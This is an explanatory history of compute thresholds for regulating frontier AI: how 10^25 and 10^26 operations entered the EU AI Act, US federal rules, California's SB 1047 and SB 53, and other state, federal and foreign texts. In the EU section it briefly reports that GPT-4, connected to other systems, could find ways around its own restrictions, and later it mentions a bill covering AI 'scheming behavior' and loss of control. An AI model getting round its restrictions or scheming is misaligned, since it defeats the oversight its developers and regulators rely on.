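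The borrowed threshold of 10^26 did not fit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which was already in the draft and compares a model with the most advanced ones. At least one model must meet that definition at any given time, and in November 2023 it was presumably GPT-4. But no known model had reached 10^26, so the draft would not have presumed that any of them had high-impact capabilities. GPT-4 might still have entered the category another way, because the draft also covered models with a large reach in the EU market and presumed such reach for any model with at least 10,000 registered business users.

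Nine days later the figure was 10^25. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relays a report by the news site Euractiv, which had seen a compromise document that automatically classed models above 10^25 as "systemic". The business-user test had moved to an annex of criteria for individual decisions. The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. Agence Europe reported that the codes of conduct Paris, Berlin and Rome had wanted were kept as a way for developers to comply with the binding rules.

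The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) shows some of the pressure for a lower number. The memo, by a policy institute that wanted stricter rules, reports that negotiators were still debating figures from 10^21 to 10^26 shortly before the final round. It counts no models above 10^26, two between 10^25 and 10^26 (one from OpenAI and, subject to confirmation, one from Inflection), and eight between 10^24 and 10^25. The institute recommended binding requirements from 10^24 upwards and complained of "unreasonably high thresholds" in some proposals.

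The Future Society argued mainly that compliance would be cheap. It estimated that even under Parliament's demanding Article 28b, the extra tests, documentation and quality management for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would cost just under €1 million, or 0.42% of an estimated €234 million total investment. The share would be 1.34% at 10^24 FLOP and 0.07% at 10^26.

The percentages are so low partly because the memo assumes that a developer buys all its chips and counts their full price as the cost of one model. The same compliance cost would be about a tenth of the roughly $10 million that Clark estimated for renting enough computing time to reach 10^25. The memo justifies its assumption by noting that cloud companies often lacked clusters large enough for the most advanced models, so developers had to buy chips. But developers can use those chips to train other models later. The burden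 at 10^25 was still small for a company such as OpenAI, but 0.42% understates it.

None of these documents records who proposed 10^25 or what argument led to its adoption. The figure lies between the Council's 10^26 and the 10^24 that outside groups wanted, which is consistent with a compromise between a Parliament that had asked for duties on every foundation model and governments that had resisted any binding duties. The mismatch between the Council's number and its wording may also have contributed.

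The Commission explained the result a few days later in a set of questions and answers, which the trade association EuPC reposted as *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Commission considered 10^25 an appropriate threshold because it captured the most advanced models of the time, "namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and likely Google DeepMind's Gemini". It said that models above the threshold were not yet well enough understood and could pose systemic risks, so it was reasonable to give their developers additional duties. It described compute as a "first proxy" for capability and expected to adjust the figure upwards or downwards.

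According to this explanation, 10^25 was chosen to include the models. The explanation doesn't identify any danger that appears at that level. Critics such as Hacker (2023), a legal scholar, thought the threshold was too high. In a statement on 9 December, Hacker approved of the duties but objected that only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded the threshold.

### How the AI Act uses the number

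Under Article 51, a general-purpose model can enter the systemic-risk category in two ways. It may have high-impact capabilities, which the Commission can assess with technical tools such as benchmarks, or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of such a model. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to qualify the first way, so the Commission does not have to prove what it can do before the duties apply.

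For the second route, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for its decision:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or related quantities such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on benchmarks and other evidence of ability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
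- its reach in the EU market, with the old test of 10,000 business users as a presumption
- the number of registered end-users

Compute is decisive on the first route but is one of seven considerations on the second, so the Commission can classify a model trained with far less than 10^25 operations, for instance because millions of people use it or because it performs unusually well. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested their figure both as a trigger and as an exemption, but the EU adopted only the trigger. Under the American order's interim rule, 10^26 served as both, because a general-purpose model below it did not have to be reported.

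The Act relies on an approximation because, according to Recital 111, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after it is on the market. The recital endorses compute only for "the state of the art at the time of entry into force". Article 51 therefore lets the Commission change the threshold without new legislation, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

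When a developer notifies the Commission that its model is above the threshold, it may argue that the model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The argument has to rest on the model's specific characteristics. A company that spent 2 × 10^25 operations on an inefficient design and got a mediocre model would have an obvious case. The developer has to supply the evidence, and if the Commission finds it insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. The word "exceptionally" suggests that the negotiators expected few developers to succeed.

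The rebuttal procedure was already in the Council's draft of 28 November. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares it to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which lets large technology companies dispute their designation as "gatekeepers" before the Commission. Under the Digital Services Act, very large online platforms have to go to court to dispute their designation. The article suggests that the negotiators allowed a rebuttal because so little was known about the risks specific to highly capable models.

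The same article calls the definitions behind the number circular. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, and high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. A harm that less advanced models can also cause might therefore not count as systemic, however widespread it became. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 listed disinformation, bias, help with weapons and many other risks, but most of these had already appeared in smaller models. One of the few new observations was that GPT-4, when connected to other systems, could find ways around its own restrictions. If the category covers only risks that are new in the largest models, it leaves out many of the risks that made people worry about them.

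### Above GPT-4 or below it

By December 2023, officials and researchers had suggested general thresholds from 10^21 to 10^27. The counts below, from The Future Society and Bas, show how much difference each power of ten made.

| Threshold | Proposed or adopted by | Known models above it in late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Anderljung and colleagues, as an example; the US order; the Council's draft of 28 November | None |
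| 10^25 | The EU's December agreement | 2, one of them unconfirmed |
| 10^24 | Bas; The Future Society | About 10 |
| 10^23 | The US order, for biological models only | About 30, counting models of all kinds |

The Commission's stated aim of capturing GPT-4 nearly determines the European figure. In the table that Bas took from Epoch AI, the next-largest model after GPT-4 is PaLM 2, with 7.34 × 10^24 operations. Any threshold between that figure and GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 would have included GPT-4 and excluded PaLM 2, and 10^25 is the only power of ten in that range. The Commission has never published this calculation, but it would have led anyone who knew Epoch's estimates and wanted a round number to 10^25.

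Those estimates were less certain than the threshold implied. Even Epoch's narrowest margin of error spans 10^25, so GPT-4's true total may have been below the EU's threshold. In that case the presumption would not have covered GPT-4, its main target, though the Commission could still have classified the model by individual decision.

The American figure can be reconstructed in a similar way, although the aim behind it is inferred. Anderljung and colleagues thought that no broadly capable model yet had sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but that regulators should assume the next generation might. A threshold based on that view has to lie above the largest existing model, and the lowest power of ten above GPT-4 is 10^26. Their paper doesn't give this reasoning, and the order's drafters may have had other motives as well, such as exempting models already on sale from the duty. *The Role of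 Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the higher figure as a way to target future systems that pose greater risks, which is consistent with either motive.

No document discussed here explains why the threshold had to be a power of ten. A figure of 3 × 10^25 would also have been above GPT-4, and 2 × 10^25 would have been just below it. Powers of ten are easy to remember and don't suggest more precision than the estimates could support. But the preference for round numbers affected coverage, because lowering the threshold by one power of ten raised the number of models covered from none to two, or from two to ten.

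The two thresholds also rest on different ideas of which models should cause concern. Anderljung and colleagues were concerned about models above an absolute level of danger, which they believed no model had reached. The AI Act compares a model with the best models of its time, so it would make little sense for its category to start out empty. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* says it is unclear whether "high impact capabilities" are the same as Anderljung and colleagues' "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", and how the EU's lower threshold relates to their higher one. If the two kinds of capability differ, there is no reason to expect the same number for both, and the Council's draft had applied a figure meant for future models to a definition that covered existing ones.

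The EU's lower threshold also carried heavier duties than the American order, which mostly required reports. The European Commission's later *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* puts the cost of training a model at the threshold at tens of millions of euros and says the figure is meant to single out the most advanced models as the state of the art evolves. If the estimates were right, 10^25 did this well at the time of the agreement. But according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the compute used for leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, it would grow tenfold, the difference between the two thresholds, in about a year and a half.

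## How the threshold changed in California's bills

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, using the threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's October 2023 executive order. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. On 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which used the same figure. Legislators had combined the figure first with benchmark performance, then with training cost, and finally with company revenue. Only the revenue condition became law.

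### SB 1047's first definition

Supporters of SB 1047 expressed the 10^26-operation threshold as a dollar cost from the start. Akin's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a law firm's note from the day after the bill appeared, put the cost of training such a model at over $100 million. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* gave the same cost and described these models as substantially more powerful than any in existence. The bill therefore initially covered no known models, as was the case with the federal order.

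SB 1047 imposed much heavier duties than the executive order, so it mattered much more which models its definition covered. Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. The developer also could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

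The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the 20 March version, describes two ways a model could be covered by the bill. Either its training took more than 10^26 operations, or its developer could reasonably expect it to perform about as well as such a model on common benchmarks. The second criterion accounted for better algorithms, so a developer that matched a 10^26 model with a tenth of the compute would still have had to comply.

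Developers would have faced uncertainty because they would have had to predict benchmark scores before training. As methods improved, cheaper models would also have reached the same performance, so the bill would eventually have covered start-ups and universities.

The introduced version had specified 10^26 operations "in 2024", according to the law firm Benesch. This may have meant that later models would count if they matched what 10^26 operations could achieve with 2024 methods. It could also have meant that the bill covered only models trained that year, and so would have regulated almost nothing. The Senate committee explained that the words had stayed in the March text by mistake, and Wiener agreed to remove them.

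The March version also let a developer avoid most of the duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in its model, with a margin for safety. The compute threshold was therefore a first filter, like the EU's, but the developer itself would have decided whether its model was exempt.

### A minimum cost

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on 18 June and approved a version without the performance alternative or the exemption. To be covered, a model now had to take more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. This excluded models below the compute threshold, which the performance alternative could have covered, as well as models above it that cost $100 million or less.

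The legal blog Inside Global Tech describes the $100 million condition as a way to exclude small companies' models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the condition to answer critics who feared that the bill would burden start-ups. In *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the committee stressed that only the legislature could change the figure.

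At first the cost condition made little difference. Foley & Lardner (2024), another law firm, noted in July that $100 million was roughly what 10^26 operations cost. Developers were to calculate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips would have used the same price as one that rented them.

But computing prices change. If 10^26 operations cost *p* million dollars, the bill covered models trained with more than

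10^26 × max(1, 100/*p*) operations

If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the effective threshold is 10^26. At Clark's estimate of $69 million, it is 1.45 × 10^26, and at $50 million it is 2 × 10^26. The bill also raised the dollar figure with inflation from 2026. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as computing became cheaper, without anyone deciding to raise it. That would have helped spare small companies but made it harder to catch dangerous models, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same compute.

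### Fine-tuned models and the power to reset the figures

The June version also set a lower threshold, 3 × 10^25 operations, which determined who was responsible when one company fine-tuned another's covered model. If the fine-tuning used at least that much compute, the result was a new covered model, and the company that fine-tuned it became its developer. If it used less, the result was a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer remained partly responsible.

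If the original model was trained with 10^26 operations, the figure is 30% of that compute, close to the European Commission's later one-third rule. But California's figure was fixed, so it would have been only 3% for a model trained with 10^27 operations.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) went through ten rounds of amendments. The 3 July text set only a compute threshold for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 operations. The August amendments added a second condition, that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That much compute then cost about $30 million, so the second condition would have exempted nobody until prices fell by two-thirds.

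Legislators used the same $10 million figure to define a derivative. Read literally, the final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. If someone spent a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning that removed a model's safeguards, the copy would have been neither a covered model nor a derivative. The legislature almost certainly did not intend this, since the bill elsewhere required developers to test for the risks of such modifications.

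The Assembly committee's amendments created a power to reset the compute figures and gave it to a new Frontier Model Division from 2027. The final text moved this power to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, and required approval from a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency had to update both figures every year, considering how much compute had been used to train models found reasonably likely to cause critical harm, the thresholds in federal law, and recommendations from academics, companies and open-source developers.

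This power was limited because the agency could not change the $100 million minimum. If it had decided that models trained with 10^25 operations were dangerous and lowered the threshold to cover them, they would still have been exempt. At $100 million per 10^26 operations, each would have cost only about $10 million to train. The agency could have exempted more models by raising the main threshold, but lowering it would have had no effect unless computing became more expensive.

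### Wiener's defence and Newsom's veto

Wiener defended the 10^26 threshold by saying that it clearly excluded models incapable of critical harm. That argument can hold even if some models above the threshold are not dangerous, and the Assembly committee itself described the bill's targets as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". But it fails if the evidence about smaller models stops being true, and the bill's only provision for that case was the agency's limited power to reset the figures.

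Newsom criticised the definition in his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025) quotes at length. He warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

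These objections have different remedies. If small models can be dangerous, a law should cover more models, perhaps by testing what they can do. If danger depends on use, a law should regulate hospitals, employers and others who use AI, as the European Commission's first proposal did in 2021. Regulating use would do little about the harms that SB 1047 listed, since someone who uses a model to design a weapon is not deploying it in a regulated setting.

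Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead a working group on the subject.

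### What the working group concluded about thresholds

The working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) on 17 June 2025. The report neither supported nor opposed any particular bill. It defines a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives closer scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Markus Anderljung, the first author of the 2023 paper that suggested 10^26 as an example, was one of the reviewers of the draft.

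They sort thresholds for AI by what they measure, and give a precedent from another field for each.

| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Employers with at most 10 workers are exempt from some US injury records |
| The cost of development | Training compute | US permits for factories that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year |
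| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | EU rules for platforms with 45 million monthly users |

The choice should depend first on what the law is for. A law meant to protect start-ups might use headcount or revenue, and one meant to prevent misuse might use tests of dangerous abilities. Bommasani and colleagues then add three practical criteria:

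- how early a developer can know the quantity
- how easily anyone can measure it, and whether experts agree on the method
- whether outsiders can check it

They cite an earlier AI rule in New York to show why the last one matters. Companies there decided for themselves whether the rule applied to them, and many then did not comply.

Compute does well on the first two criteria. Bommasani and colleagues are less certain about the third, because checking a total may require access to the data centre where the training took place. They also list compute's weaknesses and conclude that legislators should not use training compute alone. If legislators do use it, it may work best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply and selects developers for closer examination.

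They are more sceptical of general thresholds based on the developer's size. They say such thresholds could miss small companies with powerful models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and catch large companies from other industries that are only trying out AI. They find tests of risk and measures of real-world impact more promising for safety policy, but neither was ready, because there was no agreement on which tests to trust and the developer of an open-weight model may not know who uses it. They say officials should be able to change both the threshold's value and the quantity it measures, whatever legislators chose.

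Compute alone would not be enough to identify the models that the state's own experts considered most capable. Their list of frontier models for March 2025 includes Alibaba's QwQ-32B, whose name indicates about 32 billion parameters. By the formula 6 × P × D, a model of that size would need to process about 520 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than 30 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. QwQ-32B was therefore almost certainly far below California's threshold.

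### SB 53 in July 2025

SB 53 began in January as a bill to protect whistleblowers and create a public computing cluster. On 8 July, three weeks after the working group reported, Wiener added safety and transparency rules. The rules applied to any "large developer", defined as anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Compute was again the only threshold, contrary to the working group's advice.

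SB 1047 had defined its scope by model, but under this bill a company that had trained one model above 10^26 also had to publish risk assessments for its smaller foundation models, unless its safety protocol explained why they posed no material catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener's press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, said the rules applied only to a few well-resourced companies "and only to the most advanced models". That was a fair description of the companies covered, but the bill's requirements were not yet limited to the most advanced models.

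The Assembly privacy committee noted that the figure was ten times the EU's and matched SB 1047's. The bill gave the unit correctly, but the committee described large developers as those with access to 10^26 operations "per second", the same mistake the Associated Press had made a year earlier.

In a proposed finding in the July text, the legislature would have justified the number by declaring that 10^26 captured the current frontier and covered only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The committee's amendments appear to have deleted this finding, and the enacted law keeps the number without it.

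At the hearing on 16 July, the committee quoted the working group's advice to use compute only as a first filter. In response, it added a second condition, annual revenue of more than $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal for transparency rules.

The revenue condition did not address the working group's main concern. A first filter selects models for a closer look at their risks, while this condition only removed some developers from the selection. Bommasani and colleagues had also warned against this kind of threshold, though they accepted that revenue could suit a law meant to protect start-ups. An investor-funded company can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training while earning very little.

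### The September amendments

Legislators rewrote the definition again on 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the changes and attributes them to "opposition concerns", but does not identify who requested each one.

The September amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and stopped exempting companies below it. Under the July amendments, a company below the threshold had no duties, whatever it trained. Under the September text, any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a basic report on each new frontier model and disclose critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, are "large frontier developers" and must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their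 risk assessments. The change gave frontier developers with revenue below $100 million some duties and removed the heavier ones from those with revenue between $100 million and $500 million.

The amendments also limited the main duties to "frontier models", meaning those above the compute threshold. A large developer no longer had to cover its smaller models or explain why it had left them out. The law counts the compute used in later fine-tuning towards a model's total instead of setting a separate threshold for it.

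The Attorney General lost the power to change the definition. The July text would have let the office adopt new criteria by regulation from 2027, including criteria based on capabilities, but not extend the law to smaller developers or those well behind the frontier. The Department of Technology now makes an annual recommendation, and only the legislature can act on it. The department can propose more kinds of change than officials could make under SB 1047, which let them revise only the compute figures.

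The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet still objected that the law left out small developers of potentially dangerous models. Like the working group, they cited DeepSeek, and they wanted the law to focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. The higher revenue figure therefore seems unlikely to have been a concession to them. Anthropic, which supported the bill, approved of the exemptions for smaller companies.

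The table compares six versions of the two bills.

| Part of the definition | SB 1047, March 2024 | SB 1047, July 2024 | SB 1047, final | SB 53, 8 July 2025 | SB 53, after July hearing | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons and cyberattacks among the harms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
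| Similar performance as an alternative | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Minimum training cost | No | $100 million | $100 million | No | No | No |
| Separate figure for fine-tuning | No | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 and $10 million | No | No | No |
| Minimum revenue | No | No | No | No | $100 million | $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Covered developers' smaller models | Only if similar in performance | No | No | Yes, unless excluded with reasons | Yes, unless excluded with reasons | No |
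| Who can change the definition | Legislature | Frontier Model Division, compute figures only | Government Operations Agency, compute figures only | Attorney General | Attorney General | Legislature, after an annual recommendation |

All six versions included the 10^26 threshold and the main harms. The conditions that changed mostly concerned who should bear the burden of the law, and legislators could adjust them without revisiting whether 10^26 was the right figure. The duties changed even more. SB 1047 would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models and allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of training for a first violation, a maximum of at least $10 million for a covered model. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish what they do about risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The change in duties probably explains better than any change to the definition why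 Newsom could sign the second bill after vetoing the first.

The enacted law still defines a frontier model by size alone, although the veto message had objected to that. The legislature acknowledged the objection in the law's findings, which AGORA reproduces. It declared that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The law encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the threshold.

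## How the numbers spread to other laws and drafts

California's legislators took both the figure 10^26 and the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" from President Biden's executive order. The phrase is better evidence of copying than the figure. Two drafters might choose the same power of ten independently, but few would separately think to mention integer arithmetic, which developers rarely use for training. If the phrase appears in a later text, its drafters had probably read the order or something based on it, though drafters who left out the phrase may still have borrowed the number.

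### Three federal rules

The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports and supplied the threshold, so the department had little choice about the figure. Its proposed rule of September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) would have covered any training run that took over 10^26 "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)". Companies would have reported such runs each quarter, including any planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. The department counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, because counting them as one could have halved a company's total. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters.

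The order let the department change these technical conditions. The department's one proposed change was to require that a cluster be linked by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100. It kept the 10^26 threshold, although it said that figure exceeded the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use".

The proposal also repeated the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, with its examples of weapons, cyberattacks and deception. But the duty to notify applied to "any AI model training run" above the threshold, so a company would not have needed the definition to know whether to report. The reasons for the rule had also changed. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supplies for national defence. It argued first that arms manufacturers needed access to capable and reliable models, and raised misuse by hostile states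 and groups last.

The Treasury Department, which had more freedom, used the order's unit of measurement but set different thresholds in its rule on American investment in Chinese technology companies (Federal Register, 2024). Investors must notify the department of certain investments in a company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10^23 operations. The rule prohibits such investments above 10^25 operations, or above 10^24 if the system was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

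Treasury had asked for comments on three thresholds for the prohibition, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26. Several commenters wanted 10^26, partly because it would match the order. Treasury instead looked at how many large models existed at each power of ten and where they came from, and picked figures that covered Chinese models it considered relevant to national security. A prohibition starting at 10^26 would probably have covered none of those models, given what Commerce had said two months earlier about models in use. Treasury did say that it had considered other measures of ability and chosen training compute "consistent with the AI Order". Its proposed thresholds also used the words "integer or floating-point operations".

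Treasury followed the order's thresholds only loosely. It lowered the general threshold tenfold and raised the one for biological models tenfold, which narrowed the gap between them from a factor of a thousand to a factor of ten. Its definition also covered some systems regardless of compute, including those designed for military or mass-surveillance use.

Commerce used 10^26 again in January 2025, in an export rule known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule controlled the parameters of "an AI model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'" (National Law Review, *The Parting Blow*, 2025). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) calls these "controlled models". A company needed a licence to send a controlled model's parameters to any other country. Officials would presume approval for exports to 18 allies and partners, and refusal for exports anywhere else.

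The export rule exempted open-weight models that anyone could download. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the most advanced published one. The effective threshold was therefore

max(10^26, *C*)

where *C* is the compute used to train the most advanced published model. If a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models below that amount would have been free to leave the country. Controlling them would have achieved little once anyone could download something stronger.

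A company could also build on a published model without a licence, as long as its additional training stayed below 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of *C*, whichever was higher. The two limits are equal when *C* is 10^26, so the fixed figure would have applied until someone published a model above that size.

### What the repeal of the order ended

President Trump rescinded the executive order on 20 January 2025, a week after the export rule took effect. Commerce never completed its reporting rule. The export rule's authority came not from the order but from export-control and emergency-powers statutes, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces with the rule's text. The export rule remained in place for about four months after the order was rescinded.

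The Commerce Department abandoned the export rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the department told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the firm Cassidy Levy Kent, describes the decision as a move away from broad licensing towards more tailored controls. On that account, the objection was to how much the rule regulated, and a different threshold would not have resolved it.

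Treasury's rule carries out a separate order on outbound investment, so the repeal did not affect it. The prohibition was still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Undertaking a prohibited transaction* (2024) when the published copy was last checked in February 2026. Treasury's rule was the only one of the three federal rules to survive, and Treasury had rejected 10^26 as its threshold.

The 10^26 threshold lasted about a year and a half at the federal level, but states took it up. New York's legislature passed a bill with the figure in June 2025, and California enacted a law with the same figure in September. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, still calls the order's threshold the reference point for most state bills.

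### New York, Illinois and Michigan

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than "10^26 computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)". This is the Commerce proposal's wording, down to the brackets, so New York's drafters probably switched to that proposal, or a text derived from it, while keeping the number. They added a minimum computing cost of $100 million, as California had done in SB 1047.

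The June version also covered models made by distillation if the computing cost at least $5 million. CSIS attributes this to alarm over DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that reportedly cost very little to train. It argues that the provision would have missed small but powerful models made by other methods, and thinks legislators probably realised this before removing the provision.

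Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the amended act has the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test as California's SB 53. New York thus dropped the cost condition and the distillation rule but kept 10^26, the one figure that both of its models shared. A Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, uses the same threshold and revenue figure, but CSIS listed it as still under discussion in June 2026.

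The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that Illinois has also enacted a law, SB 315. It resembles the California and New York laws in structure but adds a duty to hire independent evaluators, which both states had considered and dropped. An earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, took a different approach, based on how much a developer spent.

Michigan's HB 4668 still sets its threshold in dollars and does not use 10^26. It covers a model if the developer spent more than $5 million on computing for it and more than $100 million on computing for all its models over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the sponsors wanted to reach DeepSeek-R1, whose final training run reportedly cost about $6 million but followed hundreds of experiments. The annual total would count those experiments, which a threshold based on one model's training leaves out.

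The spending test covers much smaller models. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of California's threshold. The $100 million condition would exempt small companies, but a large developer would have to comply for models that no other American state covers. The bill was far from final approval in June 2026, and CSIS suggests that Michigan might stop covering cheap models, as New York did.

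### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress used 10^26 both before and after the order's repeal. In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for federal oversight of a few extreme risks from models trained with more than 10^26 operations. To be covered, a model also had to be broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. In December 2024 Romney and colleagues introduced a bill based on the framework, but it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

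Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, eight months after the repeal of Biden's order. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to submit these systems to a Department of Energy evaluation programme before release. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. Biden's order had allowed the Secretary of Commerce to replace the same figure without asking Congress.

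The bill also covers a broader range of risks than the order, including loss of control, use of AI as a weapon by foreign adversaries, "scheming behavior" by AI systems, and serious damage to civil liberties and economic competition. A threshold of 10^26 is not a natural fit for harms to civil liberties and competition, since a much smaller model can be used for surveillance.

The phrase "integer or floating-point operations" returned to a federal text in July 2026 with the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Representative Jay Obernolte. The Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "greater than 10^26" such operations (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the total includes the original training run and any later substantial modification. California's SB 53 has nearly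 the same rule.

The similarity to state law was not a coincidence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the frontier provisions of another 2026 federal draft, the Great American AI Act, closely track the California, New York and Illinois texts. The phrase had passed from a Democratic president's order through state laws into a Republican's bill.

The FRONTIER Act pairs the compute threshold with a different condition. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, that the bill ties coverage to substantial spending on AI research and development. This could cover a company with generous investor funding but little revenue so far, which California's heavier duties might miss.

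LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September.

### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of certain large AI systems to assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The act refers to the cumulative computation used in training, in wording similar to the EU AI Act's, and leaves the figure to a presidential decree. The government chose 10^26, which is the American number and ten times the EU's threshold, and added conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is.

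Chinese drafts have used compute as a criterion without adopting 10^25, 10^26 or any other number. In 2024 the legal scholar Zhang Linghan and colleagues published a draft AI law that would treat general-purpose models as "critical" if their compute, parameters and scale of use reached an unspecified level. In a framework published later that year, China's cybersecurity standards committee suggested registering systems whose computing and reasoning abilities passed "a certain threshold". Neither document is binding.

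The United Kingdom has not adopted a compute threshold. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments that its government published in May 2024 describe the models they cover as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

### Thresholds for stopping training

People who want to ban training above a compute threshold have mostly chosen numbers other than 10^25 and 10^26, because a cap has a different purpose from a reporting rule. A reporting threshold that is too low creates paperwork, but a cap that is too low outlaws products people already use. A cap that is too high permits the systems its supporters fear.

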